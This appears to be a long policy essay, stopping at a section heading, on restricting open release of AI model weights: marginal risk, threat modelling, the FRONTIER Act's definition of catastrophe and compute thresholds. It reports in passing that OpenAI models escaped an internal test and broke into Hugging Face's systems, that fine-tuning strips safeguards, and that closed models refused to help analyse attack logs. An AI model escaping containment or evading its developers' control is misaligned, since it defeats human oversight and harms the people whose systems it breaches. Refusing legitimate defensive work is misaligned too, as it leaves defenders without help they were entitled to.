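# Designing and Evaluating a Restriction on the Open Release of AI Model Weights

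## What open release of model weights is, and what it would mean to restrict it

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Given a user's text, the program computes an answer through multiplications and additions involving the weights. Training is an automatic process that runs over vast amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights little by little until the answers become useful. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies.

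The weights produced by all that spending fit on a hard disk. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

Open release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download them, and the result is called an open-weight model. People often say "open source" instead, usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its code and a permissive licence, while most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Their licences can also be restrictive. K3's, for instance, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell hosted access to models once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot with sticking to "open weight"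 in its own materials, but *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company called the model open source.

Bengio and colleagues order the options for releasing a model by openness, from keeping it inside the laboratory to letting anyone copy it. A developer may let the public use a model only through an app, as Midjourney does with its image generator. It may also offer an API, an interface through which other people's software sends requests to the developer's machines, and may let customers adjust the model through that interface. In all these cases the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. More open developers let people download the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1, and a few releases also include training data and code. The step from API to download is the important one for a restriction,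 because the weights are then no longer only on the developer's computers.

A developer can also move along this range in stages. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how the model GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider public through an API, and only after safety evaluations to free download. (Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, co-wrote the framework, so this is partly a developer's account of its own good conduct.)

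### Fine-tuning and derivative models

Fine-tuning is further training of a working model on a much smaller set of examples. Downstream developers use it to adapt a general model to medical note-taking, for example, or to a minority language that the original company had no commercial reason to support. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it produces a new file. A model made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise modifying another model's weights is a derivative model, and there are many of them. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Alibaba's Qwen family alone is the base for roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

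Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, because a model's refusal of dangerous requests is itself a result of training. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples removed the safeguards, and in which even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data unintentionally weakened them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so built-in defences can at most make this onerous. There are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to stop refusing requests.

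Only one skilled person or team has to remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, because everybody else can then download it. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes serious computing power, which offers some protection, and Tse and colleagues think the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors for that reason. Customers have also broken the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning APIs, but the problem is less severe there because the developer can see what the customer is doing and close the account.

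### What the developer gives up

Open release removes several ways a developer can prevent or respond to misuse of a hosted model. Suppose somebody asks a hosted model for help breaking into a hospital's network. The request goes to the developer's computers, where a filter may block it. The developer can log the request, notice that the same customer has tried eleven variations, and suspend the account. If one of the variations worked, the developer can patch the model for every user at once. If the model turns out to be much more dangerous than anyone thought, the developer can take it down.

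Developers cannot monitor a model once it runs on someone else's machine. They no longer see requests, so they cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace a harmful output back to a person. Filters outside the model do not help, because whoever runs the model can switch them off. Developers also cannot withdraw access from a particular user, because there is no account to suspend. An open release makes the weights available to everyone on the same day as university researchers.

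After releasing a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make users adopt it. Some users will not hear about the new version, and those who like the flaw have a reason to keep the old one.

When developers release weights openly, the loss people mention most is the ability to recall the model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and validate their worst impulses. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it began to roll the update back three days later. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company could not withdraw in the same way. The comparison does not show that gpt-oss-120b should be recalled. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual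 users, but anyone with a stored copy can upload it elsewhere. Copies also spread fast. On 27 July 2026, the day K3's weights appeared, Willison found seven providers already serving the model through a single marketplace.

The providers that host K3 can see their customers' requests and turn customers away, so the control that Moonshot gave up has partly passed to them. They may not use it, though, and a determined user can avoid them all by renting or buying the hardware to run the model.

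People who depend on a hosted model can lose access to it. According to The National Law Review, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter in June 2026 ordering it to suspend foreign access to two of its newest hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. A French business that had built on either model would have lost access because it did not hold the weights. Defenders of open release count freedom from such decisions among its main benefits, along with privacy, lower cost and research that needs direct access to a model's internals.

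A developer can keep a model closed this year and open it next year, but cannot close it again once the weights are released. A rule meant to keep a capability out of circulation must therefore take effect before the first open model with that capability is released. Because people can download weights across borders, one country's rule may not be enough. For these reasons, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

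Irreversibility makes a harmful release worse, but it is not evidence that a given release is harmful. For example, releasing the weights of a spelling corrector is irreversible but poses little risk. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, and it has to be assessed with evidence for each model.

### How restriction became a live question

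A restriction on open release is a binding rule that forbids it, delays it or sets conditions on it. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the field and keep the option of imposing restrictions later. It also argued that prohibiting releases immediately would stop further evidence from emerging.

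Open models were then some way behind the best closed ones. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the gap at less than a year. In July, US government testers judged an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model about six months older.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said that it rivalled the top models of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that the announcement alarmed investors and that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Little of this reaction concerned misuse by criminals or terrorists. K3 still trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks,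 according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter defending open weights, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers argued that open models widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and urged US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

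Counts of the signatories differ because the list kept growing. The letter originally had 25, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave a count of 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an updated copy of the letter, lists more than 270 as of 3 August.

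Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones.

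The two documents disagree less than the commentary on them suggested. The signers oppose a prohibition that Anthropic says it does not want, and both sides accept that nobody can take back released weights. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei worries about biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while the defence takes years to develop and distribute. The signers had cybersecurity in mind, and a case from the same month supports them, though it is only one incident and is not evidence about viruses. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused, so it used open models that it could run itself.

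Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model that people run creates demand for them. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both preparing to go public, mostly sell access to models that nobody else can copy, and cheap open models push down their prices. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American labs from competition but denied that this had ever been his aim. The Decoder also relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. These interests are good reason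 to check each side's claims, but they don't settle who is right.

Amodei's testing proposal made little progress. On 4 August the White House told AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme would exclude open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Officials continued to discuss measures against Chinese models but have not restricted them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

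### Seven questions for any proposal

The debate in July was confusing partly because people used "ban" to mean several different things. Some officials were considering barring American firms from using Chinese models, which would leave Moonshot free to publish whatever it liked. The letter's signers opposed a prohibition of open weights. Anthropic wanted compulsory tests, which are not a ban but are a restriction if a developer may not publish until the tests are done. It is hard to know whether the signers would object to such tests, because their letter both asked for rigorous evaluation and warned against premature restrictions.

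A complete proposal has to answer seven questions:

1. What harm is it meant to prevent?
2. Which models does it cover, and does it cover their derivatives?
3. What trigger, such as a test result, brings the duty into force?
4. What must the developer, or anyone else, then do or refrain from doing?
5. Who enforces the rule, and with what powers?
6. Is the rule general, so that it treats equally risky models alike whoever made them?
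7. When does someone review it, and what would lead them to change or end it?

We can't tell from the slogan "ban dangerous open models" whether it would have stopped the release of K3. It settles the fourth question only roughly and the others not at all. A person who fears pandemics and a person who fears Chinese competition could both vote for it and expect opposite results. Even careful writers can be this vague. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for concrete, testable criteria for release decisions, but a few lines later declares, "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." That sentence is just as vague without a test for "safely".

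A hypothetical rule, meant to keep AI from helping untrained people make pathogens, could require developers to have an accredited laboratory test a model with its safeguards removed before they publish its weights. The rule would cover any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and any derivative of such a model. If the model gave novices substantially more help making pathogens than the models already available for download, the developer would be barred from publishing the weights. A national regulator could fine violators. The rule would apply to every developer who offers a model in the country, foreign or domestic, and would lapse after two years unless the legislature renewed it after seeing the test results.

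A developer with a finished model can work out whether this rule applies to it. The rule may well be a bad one, since the compute threshold could be in the wrong place, the laboratory may be unable to measure how much a model helps a novice, and a foreign developer may ignore the regulator and publish the weights. A critic can state each of these objections precisely and look for evidence.

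## Stating the harm a restriction is meant to prevent

A restriction on open release can achieve full compliance and still prevent no harm. Even if nobody publishes the covered models, the people the restriction was meant to stop may have been using another model all along, or may never have needed one. Whether the restriction prevented harm depends on what would have happened without it, and nobody can investigate that until someone writes down how a published model was expected to lead to harm.

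That account is a causal chain covering who obtains the weights, what they could not do before, what harm follows once they can, and which of these links the restriction breaks. One fear, for example, is that AI will help untrained people make pathogens. In that case, someone without laboratory experience downloads a model, removes its safeguards, and uses its guidance to get through the steps at which he would otherwise have failed. He orders the DNA he needs, grows the pathogen and releases it, and people die. A ban on publishing the weights breaks this chain at the download. Screening of DNA orders, which Bengio and colleagues list among society's defences, breaks it later. The argument for the ban can also fail at any link. For example, if amateurs mostly fail for lack of equipment and practice, keeping advice from them changes little.

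Proposals often do not state the harm they are meant to prevent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan whose provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term "severe risk", which the plan does not define. An evaluator of that plan could count the tests and lawsuits but could not tell whether severe risk had fallen.

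The attacker needs to be described as carefully as the harm. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers usually leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. He proposes to specify six attributes before testing starts: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The meaning of a test result depends on the attacker, because a model that explains basic cell culture may greatly help a lone amateur but not a state laboratory. Zhang compares specifying these attributes to medical trials, where researchers register their analysis in advance so that they can't adjust it to suit the results.

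### Small groups, rival states and misaligned systems

A restriction on open release is best suited to preventing attacks by small groups. A criminal gang or a terrorist cell cannot afford to train a leading model, and the developer of a hosted model can block its access. An open model is therefore its easiest way to get a capable system without safeguards, and a restriction removes that option. This works only if no comparable model is already available for download and the safeguards on hosted models are good enough that the group can't use those instead.

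A restriction on open release cannot prevent a rival state from building and using powerful models of its own, because that harm doesn't depend on publication. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei said his main worry was that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He called it "irrelevant" whether such models have open weights. The most dangerous one, he suggested, might be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. The chip controls and action against distillation that he asked for would block the harm earlier, when the models are being built. Keeping weights private doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only a hosted model's outputs.

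His argument is sound for models that the rival builds itself, but it doesn't cover a second chain, in which the rival downloads an American open model and builds on it. A restriction on American developers would break that chain, but the gain depends on how far the American model is ahead of what the rival already has. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open models themselves, so at present the gain from withholding a weaker American one would be small. Unlike a gang, a state might also be able to steal the weights of closed models. Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, although as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights. If a state can steal the weights of the best closed models, a rule against releasing less capable ones will not slow it much.

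A misaligned system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It may cause harm without any malicious person being involved, and the harm can start before release. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A restriction on open release would therefore not have applied.

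A bill in Congress already shows this kind of mismatch. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful AI systems. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, so it apparently would not have covered the breach. Another lawmaker, Suhas Subramanyam, responded to the same incident by seeking rules on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Those rules would at least address the safeguard that failed.

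Open release does matter to misalignment in a narrower way, because developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws. Bengio and colleagues count any ability to get around monitoring among these flaws. A restriction would keep a flawed model in fewer hands while people look for the flaws, but it would also leave fewer outsiders to look for them.

### Marginal risk as a difference between two probabilities

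Once the chain is written down, marginal risk has a precise form. For a stated harm and a stated period,

marginal risk = P(harm | release) − P(harm | no release)

where P(harm | release) is the probability of the harm if the developer publishes the weights, and P(harm | no release) is its probability if the developer does not. Suppose the harm is a biological attack that kills more than 50 people within five years. If analysts put its probability at 2.0% without the release and 2.3% with it, the marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.) Someone who quotes the 2.3% as the danger of the model is charging it with attacks that would have happened anyway. The difference can also be negative, if the release helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

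Both probabilities are estimates, and only one of the two scenarios happens, so nobody can directly check the difference between them. Bengio and colleagues call the estimate complex and dependent on context.

The statement of harm also has to describe the "no release" world, and much of the disagreement is about how to do so. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises a policy brief that offered two baselines for an open model, either closed models or technologies that existed before. The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. For example, an open model that helps with a dangerous laboratory step which no website explains adds a lot compared with a web search. Compared with a hosted model that has the same knowledge, it adds only the help that the hosted model's safeguards would have held back.

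OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss shows how much a model's apparent harm can depend on what it is compared with. The company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and then compared it with existing models. On a test of practical biological troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, by Zhang's account, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. So gpt-oss looked nearly harmless compared with other open models, but less so compared with a textbook. OpenAI concluded that it posed no "substantially" greater danger than existing models, open or closed, and released it.

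Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this judgement was "based on a moving target" and had no outside oversight. Including closed models in the comparison makes matters worse, because a closed model can have the same skill without everyone having access to it. A comparison of skill alone leaves out the developer's loss of control after release.

### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

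The most detailed method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
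4. Give the evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They worked through it for software that finds security holes automatically. Attackers already had such tools, some of them free, but defenders had them too, along with layered security and payments to people who report bugs. They knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model, and thought defenders could use the models better because defenders have better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk low.

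For sexual images of real people made without their consent, the answer was the opposite. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular victims, and anyone could then use those models without skill. Some victims had been documented. Yet the team did not conclude that restricting the underlying models would help, since many of them already ran on a phone or a laptop. They favoured action against the fine-tuned models and the platforms that spread the images. A high marginal risk can thus be an argument for intervening somewhere other than the release of the underlying model.

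They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They said this left those studies insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, but did not make them wrong.

The cyber result dates from February 2024 and depends on an assumption, identified in step six, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that AI agents had found previously unknown security holes and that state-linked groups had used AI tools in their operations. The conclusion therefore needs fresh evidence before anyone relies on it for a current model.

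Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk and can't handle dangers that nobody has thought of. They also explicitly set aside scenarios in which AI systems seize control, which makes the framework a poor guide to the misalignment goal. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework gives steps towards an evaluation but no exact criteria for one. A legislature that adopted it would still have to decide how large a difference is too large.

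### Small steps that add up

Bengio and colleagues keep the idea of marginal risk but add a warning. Each of a series of releases may raise the risk by an acceptable amount, while the total becomes something that nobody would have accepted in one go. The mechanism is simple. A regulator approves a model because it is only slightly more dangerous than what is available. The model then becomes part of what is available, and the regulator compares the next one with it. At no point does anyone decide to accept the whole increase. (How fast it grows depends on where the threshold sits.)

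The comparison still seems right for a decision about a single release. Refusing the tenth model does not recall the other nine, so the regulator should ask only what the tenth would add. But a restriction is a standing policy that governs a series of releases, so it should be judged by the total harm it permits.

Another reply, from the fifth step of the framework, is that defences also improve between releases, so adding up the increments may overstate the danger. If software firms use each new model to fix the holes it can find, much of the added risk may be gone before the next model arrives. This works only where defenders act quickly, and they may not.

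A regulator can also choose a fixed baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for comparisons with something other than the status quo, including hypothetical situations. The regulator could compare every new model with the tools available on a set date, or with a world that has no AI models, so that small increases in risk from successive models are counted together. The drawback is that the regulator may block a model whose capabilities anybody can already download, and gain nothing by it.

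### The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe

A bill now before the US Congress takes something close to this last approach, though its drafters may not have been thinking mainly of open models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and others on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill deals mainly with transparency, audits and emergency powers and does not prohibit open release. However, it lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can call for a new risk assessment, and it describes the harm it addresses in some detail.

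U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and it must arise from a single incident. In that incident the model must have done one of three things:

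- given help, not publicly available, with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This is a usable goal. The first item matches the fear of small groups, and the other two match the fear of misaligned systems. A rival state's military lead is not on the list, so failing to slow China would not count as a failure of the bill. The single-incident condition also excludes ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each, although they would total $2 billion, and the sexual images for which Kapoor and colleagues found the clearest marginal risk. Some of the wording remains loose, since the bill does not define "materially contribute" or give a probability at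 which a risk becomes "material".

The bill also includes a weighing of benefits, which Kapoor and colleagues left out. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and likelihood of both. The bill includes no method for measuring the two on a common scale.

The bill sets the baseline in two places that are not quite consistent. The item on weapons covers "assistance that is not publicly available". A separate provision excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". The bill defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data, which includes the leading open models.

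Suppose users can learn from an open model published last year, but not from any book or website, how to overcome a certain difficulty in making a toxin. They can learn the same thing from a new model. The exclusion does not protect the new model, because the only other source is a foundation model. But the item on weapons may not apply at all, because the assistance is arguably already "publicly available" when anyone can download last year's model. The text doesn't settle whether outputs of foundation models count as public. The developer's lawyer would argue that they do, and a regulator would answer that the exclusion would then make little sense.

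Under the regulator's reading, a model's risk is measured against sources other than general-purpose AI, so earlier dangerous models do not lower the assessed risk of a new one. This answers the objection that small increases in risk can add up across successive models. It also means that a new model can count as a catastrophic risk even if withholding it would leave everyone's abilities unchanged because its marginal risk over models already in circulation is zero.

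Even this baseline may change. If somebody posts last year's explanation on a forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model, which would make the information public for the purposes of the exclusion. A specialised biology model trained on narrow data might also count as such a source, because it falls outside the definition of a foundation model. The exclusion also refers to "information", while the item on weapons refers to "assistance", which includes several weeks of troubleshooting even when every fact involved is available in a library.

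The official summary, Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes the exclusion as covering "publicly accessible information" and omits the qualifier about foundation models. The qualifier was not new. Counsel Stack's copy of California's frontier AI law contains the same exclusion, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an earlier federal draft largely followed the state laws in defining catastrophic risk. The wording could still change. Trahan's office released a revised summary on 19 November, but the full text of the revision had not appeared by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

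### Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders

Whether a release increases or reduces harm relative to the baseline depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of the model. The signers of the July open letter expected defenders to gain more, while Amodei thought the opposite "at least as likely". His example was biology, where he cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production, to show how slow defence is even in the best case.

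The evidence on biology somewhat supports his view. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack, and added that information might not be the main obstacle. But those studies used much weaker models than today's. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, though this does not prove that the models give such help. They also cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. AI could also speed up the development of treatments and the detection of outbreaks, but laboratories and health agencies do much of that work, and a developer could vet them and supply them with a closed model.

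In cybersecurity the evidence is more evenly divided. Defenders can run a model on their own code before an attacker sees it, and a fix can reach many machines quickly. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown security holes, reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025. However, defenders have to guard against every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Zhang adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the systems most likely to be attacked. He cites an early poll of experts suggesting growing agreement that attackers may benefit more, at least in the short term.

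Most of this evidence concerns AI in general, not open weights. Big Sleep is Google's own tool, and its success does not show that defenders need models they can download. Hugging Face's use of open models after the July breach is more relevant, but it is one case. The poll is similarly limited, since an advantage for attackers who use AI does not necessarily come from open release. To provide evidence for or against a restriction, a study would have to compare what attackers and defenders can each do with open models and with hosted ones.

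The testing that Amodei proposed can show what a model is able to do, but the balance also depends on things that no test of the model can measure, such as how quickly hospitals install updates and how long a vaccine takes. The balance may well differ between fields. The FRONTIER Act puts cyber weapons and biological weapons in the same clause, with the same threshold of deaths and damage. A restriction based on that clause could be justified for one and harmful for the other, so an evaluator would need a separate estimate for each.

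## Deciding which models are covered by compute, spending and modification

Estimating the marginal risk of even one model takes experts and money, and developers publish far too many models for anyone to examine them all. Most pose almost no danger. A restriction therefore needs a cheap first filter to pick out the few that deserve a closer look. Laws in Europe and America mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

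The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, because they have to reserve the computers in advance. Testing has to wait until the model exists. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, developers should estimate the total before the main training run. If they expect to exceed the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and increasing either usually makes a model more capable.

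*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for danger, since some models that took a lot of compute are of little concern and some that took much less could be risky. It recommends using compute only as an initial filter. The Commission's examples include a weather model trained with 10^24 operations, which would not help someone make a poison. The Commission deals with such cases by also asking whether the model can do a wide range of tasks.

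Any particular number is also somewhat arbitrary, and technical progress will make it outdated. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a Californian policy report, concedes that fixed quantities are particularly likely to become obsolete. But it also points out that governments set speed limits even though there is no deep reason to choose 65 miles per hour over 66.

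### Estimating a model's compute

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word). For such models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the work done on each token. The computer needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The Commission applies the formula to an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

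6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22

Another model on the Commission's list has 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. It has less than a sixth of the previous model's parameters but took nearly twice the compute to train.

Many of the largest open-weight models are not dense. They use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters work on any one token, and the formula then needs the number of active parameters. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives 671 billion parameters in all, 37 billion of them active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

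6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25, about eighteen times the correct figure. This would change the model's legal status, because the European threshold is 10^25.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, and gets about 10^23 operations. A regulator who doubts a developer's figure can check it by using both methods. Neither method helps much when a model is close to the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are within 30%, so a developer who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have used slightly more than 10^25.

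The rule also has to specify which operations count. The Commission includes all those that contributed to the model's capabilities before release. If a developer privately generates 100 training examples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Safety evaluations don't count, nor do failed experiments that only informed the staff.

### The European and American lines

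The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but must supply the evidence and can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

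Crossing the threshold matters more to open developers because they lose an exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who release smaller models under a free and open-source licence need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. Above the threshold, they must do all of this and also evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. Every developer needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, whatever the model's size. Crossing the threshold does not by itself bar a developer from publishing weights.

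Some open-weight developers never qualified for the exemption. The Commission's examples of disqualifying licence terms include a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses. Kimi K3's licence would probably be disqualified because it requires larger companies that sell hosted access to sign a separate agreement.

American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10^26, ten times higher than Europe's. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models above that figure. California's SB 1047 used it too, but the governor vetoed the bill, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) recounts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law, also use it. The law firm Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024) notes that no publicly known model had exceeded 5 × 10^25 by April 2024. The American threshold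 was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, while Europe's covered models that already existed.

The FRONTIER Act keeps this threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives text misprints it as "10✖26", which is 260, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office correctly gives 10^26. The bill would also override much of what California and New York require of developers on catastrophic risk.

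An earlier federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have covered a model only if it passed 10^26 operations and was either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cyber operations. Naming those fields looks like an attempt to reach specialised tools, but the bill would have missed a small, dangerous biology model that fell below the compute threshold.

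### Revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act also sorts developers by size. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit and register with the Commerce Department. To count as large, a company and its affiliates must have had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Very large developers must also hire a licensed outside body to judge continually whether their precautions are adequate.

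A company must meet both the spending and revenue conditions to enter a tier. A company that spends $12 billion over three years, gives its weights away and takes in $3 billion counts only as large, so it doesn't have to hire an outside body. If it sold access to the same model and took in $6 billion, it would have to hire one. The bill counts security and evaluation as development spending, so a company near the boundary could also move into a higher tier by testing more.

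A developer's size is a poor basis for a restriction on open release, because a criminal who downloads a dangerous model gets the same help from it whether the developer made $50,000 or $50 billion last year. Regulators may also have trouble seeing the accounts of a private company abroad. Size is a reasonable basis for expensive duties, since a university spin-off can't easily pay for a permanent team of outside assessors.

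*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists measures that a law could use instead of compute, including the number of users. A user count would work for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't count the people who run their own copies.

### Early proposals that would have caught existing models

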